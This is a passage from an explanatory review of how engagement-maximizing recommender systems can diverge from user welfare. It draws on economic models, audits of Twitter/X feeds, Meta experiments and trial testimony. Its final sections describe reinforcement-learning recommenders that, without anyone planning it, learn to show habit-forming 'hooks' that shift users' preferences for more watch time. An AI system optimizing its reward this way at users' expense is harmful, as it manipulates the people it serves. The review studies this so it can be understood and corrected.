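Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when a platform overlooks these exceptions. The platform aims only to make its users happy, and its one mistake is to treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

Each user has two selves. When an item appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. When it doesn't, her reflective self decides. The reflective self looks ahead to everything the rest of the session is likely to bring, including items that she will watch on impulse, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues measure welfare by what the reflective self gains. Four numbers describe the user's situation:

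- **Moreishness** ($p$) is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- **Span** ($q$) is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Value** ($\bar v$) is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- **The outside option** ($W$) is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains $\bar v - W$ from each item. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the items are worth nothing to her and she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. She overruns by an average of $p/(1-p)$ items, and each one costs her $W$. Adding the phases together gives

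$$\text{utility} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose Ana's outside option is worth 1, an average item is worth 3, and the span is 0.5. The platform then tries feeds that are more and more moreish:

| Moreishness | Items per session | Ana's utility |
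|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's sessions triple in length while her gain from them falls to zero. Each test looks successful to the platform until one more small change makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

Ana quits because she knows that once she opens the app, she will stay too long. She has no habit, and her tastes never change. Becker and Murphy also explain why people go cold turkey, but in their theory the cause is a strong habit. If Ana underestimated how long she would stay, she would keep using the app even when it made her worse off. A real platform would lose users more gradually, because people differ in what else they could do with their time.

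### What a longer session can mean

Longer sessions can also mean that a user is better off. If the platform finds content that holds Ana's reflective interest for longer, raising the span from 0.5 to 2/3 with no moreishness, her sessions grow from two items to three and her utility rises from 4 to 6. If the platform instead raises moreishness from 0 to 0.5, her sessions also grow to three items, but her utility falls from 4 to 3. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session lengths alone.

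Moreish content can also be better. Suppose an item's value is $3 + 2p$, where $p$ is its moreishness. Ana's utility then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at a moreishness of 0.5, where she watches three items. A platform that maximises engagement would raise moreishness to about 0.88, where she watches 9.5 items and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her utility only up to a moreishness of 0.5.

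Even for users without an impulsive self, engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare if people take longer to get what they came for. Suppose one short video teaches Ana to fix a tap, while a rival channel spreads the same lesson over a series. With short videos of value 3 and span 0.5, she watches two and gains 4. With a series of value 1.5 and span 0.75, she watches four and gains 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content or, like the series, has a longer span and a lower value.

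Engagement is therefore a good guide to user welfare when no item is very moreish and all items have similar value. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 5 percent, every value is within 0.1 of 3, and Ana's best feed would hold her for two items. Maximising engagement then lowers her utility by at most 0.56, from about 4. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can keep refilling without harming guests, and moreish content to potato chips.

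A platform could find out which kind of content it is serving by asking users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. With a moreishness of 0.75 and the other numbers as in the table, a session of one item is worth 2 to Ana on average, a session of two or three is worth 2.2, and a session of ten leaves her 1.5 worse off than if she had stayed away. A rise followed by a fall suggests that the content is valuable but hard to stop watching.

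Another way is to count the users who quit. Suppose Ben is like Ana except that his outside option is worth 1.5. At a moreishness of 0.5, both watch three items per session. At 0.7, Ben has quit and Ana watches 4.3. The average session among active users has grown by 44 percent, but Ana and Ben's combined viewing has fallen from six items to 4.3.

### More options, more chances to act on impulse

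Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to menus, such as a page of suggested videos, where the user has to pick what comes next. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but a thumbnail can trigger it again. The user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that appeals to her impulsive self. If none does, her reflective self takes the most valuable option or leaves.

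Suppose each thumbnail has a 10 percent chance of triggering an impulsive pick. The chance of an impulsive pick is then 10 percent with one option, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. A larger menu is also more likely to include a good video. If half of all videos are worth 4 to Ana and the rest 1, a single suggestion has a 50 percent chance of being worth 4, while a menu of five has a 97 percent chance of including at least one such video. But she benefits from the larger menu only if no thumbnail triggers an impulsive pick first.

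A platform that tests several menu sizes and keeps the one with the most engagement will therefore tend to show more options than is best for its users. But a user who expects a large menu to keep her on the platform longer than she wants may become pickier about when to stay, and Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which a larger menu shortens her visits and makes her better off.

### Temptation and what else she could be doing

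Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, focus on which item people pick instead of how long they stay. In their model, every option has an enrichment $u$, which is what the user would gain from it, and a temptation $v$, which is its immediate pull. They leave open what counts as enrichment. It could be long-term benefit or whatever the user says she wants. She picks the option with the highest score,

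$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on enrichment when choosing. The platform's menu always competes with something she could do elsewhere.

Suppose Ana's $\lambda$ is 0.25, and she has these options:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lecture | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
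| Off the platform: scrolling another app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If Ana would otherwise scroll through another app, the platform serves her best by recommending the science show, which she watches for a gain of 6. If it recommended the lecture instead, she would ignore it and scroll. If she would otherwise study, the platform should recommend the lecture, because she will ignore it and study, for a gain of 9. The platform can't tell from her clicks whether she would otherwise scroll or study, because in both cases she would pick the science show or the cat video and turn down the lecture.

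An extra recommendation can also hurt the user. If the platform adds the cat video to a menu with the science show, she picks the cat video and her gain falls from 6 to 1. Under revealed preference, an extra option could not hurt her, since she could always ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round, allowing for the chance that the user will do something else, without planning further ahead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option will come up, and that watching an item doesn't change the user's tastes. If watching did change them, one round's choice would affect later ones, and considering each round separately could lead to a worse strategy.

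In simulations with 1,000 users, this strategy produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone, even when the platform had to estimate enrichment and temptation from clicks and ratings. However, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives elsewhere, because it kept people away from those alternatives. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the data contained no clicks. They had to simulate the choices, so that test can't show how the strategy would affect real viewers. They also note that the model suits services such as Netflix better than social feeds, where people see nearly everything the platform recommends.

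### Items that a few people love

Even if people always choose what is best for them, engagement can mislead, because a click counts the same whether a user loves a video or only just prefers it to doing nothing. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) builds a model around this limitation.

The platform in the model shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth $(1-p)/p$ to its fans, a small fraction $p$ of users, and −1 to everyone else. If 1 percent of users are fans, each values it at 99. Picking nothing is worth 0. Values vary randomly around these numbers, so even someone who dislikes niche items occasionally picks one.

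A user shown two popular items picks one of them 84.5 percent of the time. If the platform replaces one popular item with a niche one, the rate at which users pick something rises to nearly 100 percent for fans of that item and falls to 75.5 percent for everyone else. The platform therefore gains at most 15.5 percentage points of engagement from each fan, however much they love the item, and initially loses 9 points from each other user. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items.

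The proposed alternative starts every user with a mixed menu of one popular and one niche item, and switches to popular items for those who pass over the niche one. When fans are very rare, a user who isn't a fan sees about 1.1 mixed menus on average before the switch. For a patient platform with a discount factor of 0.99, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12 percent and raises average utility by 53.4 percent. For a myopic platform, engagement falls by 10.6 percent and utility rises by 29.3 percent.

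The large gain in utility depends on the model's assumption that halving the number of fans roughly doubles what each one gains, so their total benefit hardly shrinks as they become rarer. Real niches may not work like that. The gain is also an average, and nearly all of it goes to a few people. But the reason engagement and user welfare diverge doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Besbes and colleagues found the same pattern when strong fans were rare in simulations with other distributions of taste, which the platform didn't know at the start. A platform that never shows niche items also gets no evidence that it is wrong, because it never records anyone choosing one.

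### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

These models explain how engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking by predicted engagement would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

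Overall, people rated Twitter's selection of tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, but they rated its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, its ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did, but its selection of political tweets was not the one people said they wanted.

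Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers had a lower opinion of those opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so the researchers had collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets hostile to the reader's opponents was about the same. The feed was an improvement if welfare means getting what one asks for, but someone who thinks people benefit from hearing the other side might disagree.

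The audit has several limits. It took a snapshot of each feed, and people rated tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Twitter also influenced the chronological feed, since its recommendations help determine whom people follow. People may also say they want what they think they should want.

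Two studies found larger gaps by letting people shape a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred these feeds 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent. Feeds based on a structured manual method of stating preferences did little better than the baseline, at 33 percent to 28, so the way a platform asks people what they want affects how well the feed suits them.

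### Feeds that rank by survey answers

Constant questions would annoy users, so platforms ask rarely and train a model to predict the answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears on about 0.5 percent of views, and users click on it less than 2 percent of the time, so there is fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. In a seven-day experiment in two parts of the service, the system raised reported satisfaction by 0.9 percent and watch time by 0.6 percent in one part, and raised both by 0.5 percent in the other.

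Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger effects from asking users how well a video matches their interests. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. In the surveys, users said that only 48.3 percent of the videos Meta's old rules had classed as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent.

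In both tests, satisfaction and engagement rose together, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when a platform finds better content. But a company has little reason to launch or publicise a change that makes people happier but less likely to use its app, so published tests are weak evidence of how often the two conflict.

A company can also choose a survey question because the answers predict engagement. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta researchers, compared three questions, asking users whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. Answers about returning best predicted whether users came back the next day, and ranking by predicted answers to that question raised engagement and retention in a 14-day experiment. But a person can expect to return to something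 she would rather give up. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time, so the two questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

Survey answers have their own biases. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) presents a correction for them and reports further gains from adding it to Li and colleagues' method. Its seven-day experiment measured satisfaction by retention, viewing time, likes and similar behaviour, so it can't show whether people considered themselves more satisfied.

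### When past impulses shape the next menu

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform doesn't update the feed in response to what the user does. A real platform records impulsive choices along with all the others and uses them to help decide what to show the user next.

Suppose Ana sees menus of ten videos, five about science and five about celebrity gossip. Each gossip thumbnail has a 20 percent chance of triggering an impulsive pick. When none does, she thinks about it and picks science 70 percent of the time. With five gossip thumbnails, 67 percent of her picks are impulsive, and gossip gets 77 percent of all her picks. Each month, the platform sets each subject's share of the menu to its share of her picks the month before. The second month's menus have eight gossip videos, which get 88 percent of her picks, and the third month's have nine. The menus then stop changing. Gossip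 now makes up 91 percent of what she watches, which makes it look from the log as if she prefers it.

Ana's tastes don't change in this example, and her viewing isn't path dependent. The menus would have ended up with nine gossip videos even if they had started with one. If watching gossip also gave her a taste for it, her considered choices would shift too, and it would be harder to say which of her preferences should count.

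*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a similar loop on X. In autumn 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users and asked about their personal values, such as caring and tradition. A language model identified the values expressed in each post. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

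Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore lead the system to show her more of them, giving her more to argue with. The evidence is thin. The study covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8 percent of these, as they did of engagement overall, there were only about 65. It also didn't test whether replying to such posts causes X to show more of them.

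## When a platform profits from exploiting habits

The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model harms its users by mistake, because it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier people. A platform could also have a financial reason to give people something worse today, if the habit this creates will bring more use tomorrow. The argument that platforms have such a reason rests on five premises:

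1. What the platform shows a user today changes what she will want tomorrow.
2. The platform can predict this change.
3. The platform earns more when she uses it more, whether or not she benefits.
4. She does not fully foresee the change.
5. Neither her freedom to leave nor competition from other platforms stops it.

If all five are true, a platform that values future income will sometimes choose the menu that is worse for the user. Nobody at the company has to intend this, since software that learns from long-run engagement can arrive at the same menus (the next section explains how).

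### A hook that pays off later

Suppose Ana visits a platform twice, and each time it shows her either a calm item or a hook. Benefit here means how much she says the next day that the visit was worth to her.

| Item | Minutes, first time | Minutes, once watched before | Benefit each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm item | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Hook | 8 | 20 | 2 |

A myopic platform compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows the calm item. It faces the same choice on Ana's second visit and shows the calm item again, so her total benefit is 6.

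A far-sighted platform also counts the second visit, discounted by $\gamma$. Two calm items bring it $10 + 10\gamma$ minutes and two hooks $8 + 20\gamma$, so it prefers the hooks if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.2. It gives up two minutes on the first visit to gain ten on the second, and Ana's total benefit falls to 4.

Here, a platform that plans ahead is worse for Ana than a myopic one, although people often hope that companies would treat their users better if they thought further ahead. But even a myopic platform will show her the hook if she has already watched it on a rival service, because it will then hold her for 20 minutes right away.

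The far-sighted plan fails if the hook drives Ana away. Suppose she quits after her first hook with probability $q$ but never quits after a calm item. Without discounting, the hooks yield an expected $8 + 20(1-q)$ minutes, against 20 from the calm items, so the platform does better with the calm items if $q$ is above 40 percent. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the threshold falls to 30 percent because the extra minutes on the second visit count for less.

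### Can platforms create habits and predict them?

There is good evidence that using an app leads to more use later. In the phone experiment, people continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and these users spent much less time on Facebook afterwards. But both experiments reduced people's total use for weeks, a far bigger change than swapping one item on a menu, so neither shows that a few recommendations can create a lasting habit.

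Platforms predict short-term behaviour in detail, and Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* shows that the company does this for notifications as well as for reels. For Instagram, Meta (2022) describes estimating what a reminder changes, which is harder than predicting what a user will do. Its engineers used causal methods to identify very active users who would probably see new posts without a daily reminder, and cut the number of reminders. A platform that wanted to exploit habits would need the same kind of estimate.

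Habits are difficult to exploit because they may take months to appear in the data, whereas a user responds to a notification within hours or days. However, a platform can show two versions of a feed to two random groups for a year and keep whichever brings more use, without forecasting each person's habits. This would find features that are habit-forming on average, even if nobody at the company understood why.

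### When a subscription removes the incentive

Advertising gives a platform a reason to care how much people use it. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, write that TikTok's recommender has two key metrics, time spent on the app and continued use over time, neither of which measures benefit to the user. But advertisers want customers, and someone who scrolls half asleep may buy less per minute than someone who is enjoying herself. In Ana's example, if the platform earned less than 71 percent as much from a minute on the hook as from a minute on the calm item, it would prefer the calm item even if it didn't discount the future.

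A subscription seems to solve the problem more directly. Suppose Ana pays for each visit, and will pay at most the benefit she gets. Calm items then earn $3 + 3\gamma$ and hooks earn $2 + 2\gamma$, so calm items earn more whatever the discount factor. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) prove more generally in *Addictive Platforms* that when platforms charge a flat price for joining and earn nothing from attention, they don't make their services addictive at all, because this would reduce what people are willing to pay.

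In their model, people pay before any habit has formed, but real subscribers decide each month whether to renew, and by then they may have a habit. Suppose that after watching the hook once, Ana would feel restless without it and would pay 3 to avoid that feeling. Since the second visit also gives her a benefit of 2, she would now pay up to 5 for it. The hooks then earn $2 + 5\gamma$, which is more than the calm items earn if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The subscription raises the threshold for $\gamma$ from 0.2 under advertising to 0.5, but a patient platform would still choose the hook.

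In the Facebook experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that participants valued Facebook less after four weeks away, which suggests that use can raise willingness to pay. But the break may have taught participants that they could manage without Facebook, in which case their earlier valuation was partly a mistake and not the result of a habit. A subscription works best when people can easily give up the service and a month's use gives them a fair idea of what it is worth.

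### What users don't see coming

In the phone experiment, people foresaw their later use but did little in advance to change it. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users' foresight only stops the platform from making them worse off than if they had stayed off the platform.

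Users can also misjudge what the platform knows. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that sells products whose quality the buyer learns slowly. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults go unnoticed for a while because an attractive feature hides them or the harm comes later. The platform learns which products are glossy by watching similar customers, and the buyer doesn't realise that it knows.

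Suppose a good game is worth $1 a month to Ana and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks a new game has a 50 percent chance of being good, and that half of all bad games are glossy. She would soon notice the flaws in a bad game without gloss. So if she plays for some time and notices nothing wrong, she raises her estimate to 67 percent and will pay up to 67 cents a month.

Now suppose the platform knows that this game is glossy and worthless, and that Ana will keep paying for as long as the gloss lasts. A game without gloss has a 67 percent chance of being good, but if it is bad, she will find out and stop paying. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more by selling her the worthless game.

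If gloss wears off quickly, the same data helps Ana. The platform expects her to see through a glossy game soon, so it earns more by steering her to games without gloss. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform and its buyers then both gain on average from the platform's extra knowledge. But when gloss lasts, a bigger catalogue can make buyers worse off. In Ana's example, each game has a 25 percent chance of being glossy, so a catalogue of ten has a 94 percent chance of including at least one glossy game.

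Ana's tastes never change in this model. She loses money because she doesn't ask why the platform is offering her this particular game. If she treated every surprising offer as a trick, the platform could no longer use its data to fool her or to help her. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which often let new players succeed early and make money from in-game purchases. Those players pay with money instead of attention, so charging users directly doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation.

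### When platforms compete for the same hour

Cooper and Arnao think competition would help protect Ana. They argue that social media companies can neglect quality because people stay where other users are, and because established platforms have the data to make their feeds more engaging. With serious rivals, they say, platforms would have to design their services around what users want. Ichihashi and Kim are less hopeful, concluding that the effect of competition depends on how much spare time people have.

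In the model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. Addictiveness lowers the total value Ana gets from joining but raises the value of one more minute once she is there. This could happen through habit, for example, if her early use sets a standard for later use, so that she needs more time on the platform to feel as satisfied as before. Ana foresees this when she decides which platforms to join, but afterwards she divides her time according to what appeals to her at that moment. Platforms earn money from the time she spends, so they want to be as addictive as they can without putting her off joining.

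In the paper's main numerical example, spending $a$ hours on a platform with addictiveness $d$ is worth

$$u(a,d) = 1 - e^{-(a-d)}$$

and each hour costs Ana 0.5 in other things she could have done. (The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so hours are just for illustration.) If a single platform had no addictive features, she would want to spend 42 minutes on it. Solving the model for two amounts of spare time gives these results:

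| Ana's spare time | Platforms | Addictiveness of each | Ana's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 36 minutes | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 hour | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 hour | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If Ana has 36 minutes and only one platform to use, that platform gets all of them and gains nothing by becoming addictive. If two platforms share the 36 minutes, each can take time from the other by becoming slightly more addictive, so both do. They still end up with 18 minutes each, and Ana is worse off than she would be with one platform.

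If a user has an hour to spare, a platform with no competitors can get more of her time by being addictive, and it makes itself so addictive that she hardly cares whether she joins. Two competing platforms can't make themselves that addictive, because she could drop one and spend more time on the other. Competition therefore helps her only when she has time to spare, and hurts her otherwise.

This competition may hurt the platforms too. Ichihashi and Kim show that if addictive features are expensive enough to develop, every platform would earn more under a common limit on addictiveness. Without a limit, each platform spends money on features that mostly take users' time from the others.

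A cap on Ana's use reduces what platforms can gain from addictiveness. If she has an hour but a rule limits her total use to 42 minutes, a lone platform removes its addictive features and her gain rises from 0 to 0.15. With two platforms, the same rule raises her gain only from 0.07 to 0.11, because they still compete for shares of the 42 minutes. A limit of 30 minutes on each platform raises it to 0.29, because neither can get more than the half hour she would give it anyway, so neither has a reason to be addictive. She can't achieve this by limiting her own use, since one user's limits won't change how a platform designs its service for everyone.

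Flat prices also remove the addictive features, but the platforms then keep much of the value as profit. A lone platform charges Ana everything the service is worth to her. When she has an hour to spend and two platforms to choose from, each charges 0.13 and she gains 0.02, compared with 0.07 from the free, somewhat addictive versions. Addictiveness makes an extra half hour on one platform more valuable to her, so she can more easily do without the other, and both have to offer her a better deal.

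These results depend on the assumption that whatever captures attention also lowers quality. Ichihashi and Kim find that if platforms compete by adding features that make a service both better and more absorbing, competition improves quality regardless of how much time people have. The model also leaves out friends and other users, who are central to Cooper and Arnao's explanation of why people don't switch.

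TikTok's rise hints at which kind of competition is more common. Cooper and Arnao point out that YouTube and Instagram responded with similar feeds, which still maximised predicted engagement. *Takeaways*, a CNN report by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle on a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, describes a document in which Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that his personal goal was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company used time to measure its progress against competitors. That is compatible with improving the service, but Instagram would also count minutes taken from TikTok as progress, regardless of their value to users.

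### When some users ignore the harm

Ichihashi and Kim assume that platforms are identical and that users know what they are joining. Banchio and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, a dominant platform and a weaker rival each choose how much harmful content to show, meaning content that makes users worse off but keeps them on the platform longer. Informed users take the harm into account when they choose between the platforms, while naive users ignore it.

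In one numerical example, each user who joins the dominant platform spends 8 units of time on it if its feed is entirely harmful. Informed users won't join such a platform, but they will accept a feed that is 70 percent harmful, on which everyone spends 7.4 units. Without a rival, the platform therefore shows only harmful content if fewer than 7.5 percent of users are informed, and otherwise limits harmful content to 70 percent of the feed.

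The rival can attract informed users with a feed that contains no harmful content. To be sure of keeping them, the dominant platform would have to cut the harmful share of its feed to 46 percent, and everyone would then spend only 6.9 units of time on it. The platform gains from this only if more than about 13 percent of users are informed.

| Informed users | Harmful share without a rival | Dominant platform's harmful share with a rival |
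|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 100% about 95 percent of the time, otherwise 60–70% |
| 20% | 70% | 46% |

When 10 percent of users are informed, competition makes users worse off on average. Without a rival, the dominant platform would keep the informed users if a feed that is 70 percent harmful were enough to keep them. When a rival offers them something better, the dominant platform usually stops trying to keep them and shows the naive users only harmful content.

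When only 5 percent of users are informed, the rival makes no difference to anyone's welfare. The informed users move to the rival, but they have no other acceptable platform, so the rival adds harmful content until they gain nothing from being there. A better rival would add more harmful content. When 20 percent are informed, the dominant platform improves its feed to keep them, which also protects the naive users because they see the same feed.

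This protection would weaken if the platform could tell the two groups apart, because it could then show a milder feed to the informed users and a more harmful one to the rest. In the model, a user's type is private, but on a real platform her past engagement might reveal it. The percentages depend on numbers that Banchio and colleagues chose for illustration, so they aren't estimates of how many informed users a real market would need.

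### Would exploited users leave?

The platforms' best reply is that exploitation is bad for business. Someone who regrets her evenings on an app will eventually use it less or delete it, and she may tell her friends why. A bad reputation attracts regulators and makes it harder to hire good engineers. Advertisers prefer users who are in a good mood and trust what they see. A company that expects to exist in 20 years therefore has good reason to care about satisfaction, even when exploiting habits would bring in more money this month.

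Meta's executives made part of this argument under oath. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mark Zuckerberg quizzed on kids’ Instagram use in social media trial* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's testimony that the company had moved from goals for time spent to a focus on usefulness, because it assumed people use a service more if it is valuable to them. Mosseri had testified the week before that profitable decisions that harm people's well-being are not good for the company in the long run.

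The reply can be right even if hooks rarely drive people away. Suppose Ana keeps visiting until she quits for good. If she has a 10 percent chance of quitting after each hook, she makes 10 visits on average and spends 188 minutes on the platform. If she has only a 4 percent chance of quitting after each calm item, she makes 25 visits and spends 250 minutes, so calm items are more profitable to a patient platform. But the habit might keep her from leaving. If she were no more likely to quit after a hook than after a calm item, she would spend 488 minutes with hooks. The platform's interest in retention therefore protects users only if those who are worse off leave.

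Meta has found at least one case where sending fewer notifications eventually increased use. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting company analysts, describes a year-long test in which some Facebook users received only a few of the most relevant notifications. They visited less at first, but their use gradually recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more and were more satisfied. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a system designed to avoid repetition sent far fewer notifications and raised the rate at which people clicked on them.

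Personalized feeds also give people something they like. In research on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, discussed in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, users with a chronological feed liked the content less and spent much less time on the platform, as the reply predicts.

Notifications are an easy case, however, because they interrupt people who are doing something else, and too many soon become annoying. But someone who enjoys scrolling through a feed and regrets it later that night may well return the next evening.

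Facebook has also faced a conflict between maintaining use and showing fewer posts that users consider bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports on experiments in which the company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and demoted posts it predicted they would call bad. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. Facebook approved a weaker version that left more of those posts in people's feeds and did not reduce use. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

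The experiment doesn't prove that Facebook put engagement ahead of its users' welfare, because a post that is bad for the world may still be good for the person who reads it. Use might also have recovered after a year, as it did in the notification test. If so, discouraging early results led the company to give up a change that was in its long-run interest. The reply holds only if companies act on their long-run interest, which they can't do reliably if they judge changes by short tests.

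The documents shown to the Los Angeles jury can also be read in more than one way. According to Duffy and colleagues, a 2022 list of "milestones" projected that average daily time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said these were results the company expected if it did good work, rather than goals. The jury later found Meta and YouTube negligent (ABA Journal, 2026), but the verdict does not settle which account of the milestones is correct.

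Another document looks more like the hook in Ana's example. It said that to do well with teenagers, the company had to bring them in as tweens. (Instagram's rules require users to be at least 13.) Zuckerberg estimated that teenagers bring in less than 1 percent of Instagram's revenue, since most have little money to spend and so aren't valuable to advertisers. A myopic company would have little reason to pursue them, but a far-sighted one might want them early if habits formed at 12 last into the years when advertisers will pay to reach them.

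## Algorithms that learn to shift preferences, and how to judge the shift

Software can find the hook in Ana's example by trial and error, without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that bring more reward. Suppose it shows some new users two calm items and others two hooks, and its reward is the total number of minutes they spend over both visits. People like Ana spend 20 minutes on the calm items and 28 on the hooks, so the program shows more hooks. It can do this without representing habit or harm. When recommendations change what a user wants, as they do with Ana, the change is called an induced preference shift. The program keeps producing this shift because Ana's new tastes lead her to spend more minutes.

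Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and that a strong liking can bring more engagement than a mild one. If the reward is long-run engagement, any sequence of menus that moves people towards stronger or better-supplied tastes will score well. YouTube and Meta have both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so this kind of training is not just theoretical.

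### Training on the next click

A system that learns only from the present visit shows the calm item, as the myopic platform did. The time Ana would later spend on hooks doesn't count toward its reward, so it has no incentive to change her tastes.

A recommender system can change users' tastes by accident. The system in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* treats tastes as fixed, although its recommendations change them. Under some conditions, it still learns what people like. But the more it relies on its current best guess instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise their tastes.

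*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can favour some kinds of content even when its reward is exactly what benefits the user. This happens because the system learns only when people react, and people react to some items more than others. Suppose half of viewers react to an angry post and a tenth react to a documentary. A system that repeats each item until somebody reacts will show the documentary ten times on average and the angry post twice. A system that drops items after a few viewings without a reaction will favour the angry post. Dai and colleagues prove that algorithms with good long-run performance can lean either way, so a company can't tell from a high score what kind of content its algorithm is promoting.

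### How selection brings the incentive back

Suppose a company trains ten versions of its recommender, each to maximize only the minutes watched in the current visit. It tries each version for a month on a separate group of users, then copies the one with the most total viewing. Nine versions start new users on the calm item and keep showing it, so a user who visits daily watches for 300 minutes in 30 days. The tenth starts them on the hook by mistake. From the second visit on, they watch the hook for 20 minutes per visit, so even a myopic system keeps showing it, and a daily visitor's total is 588 minutes. The company therefore copies the tenth version, whose mistake changed users' tastes, even though no version learned to plan ahead.

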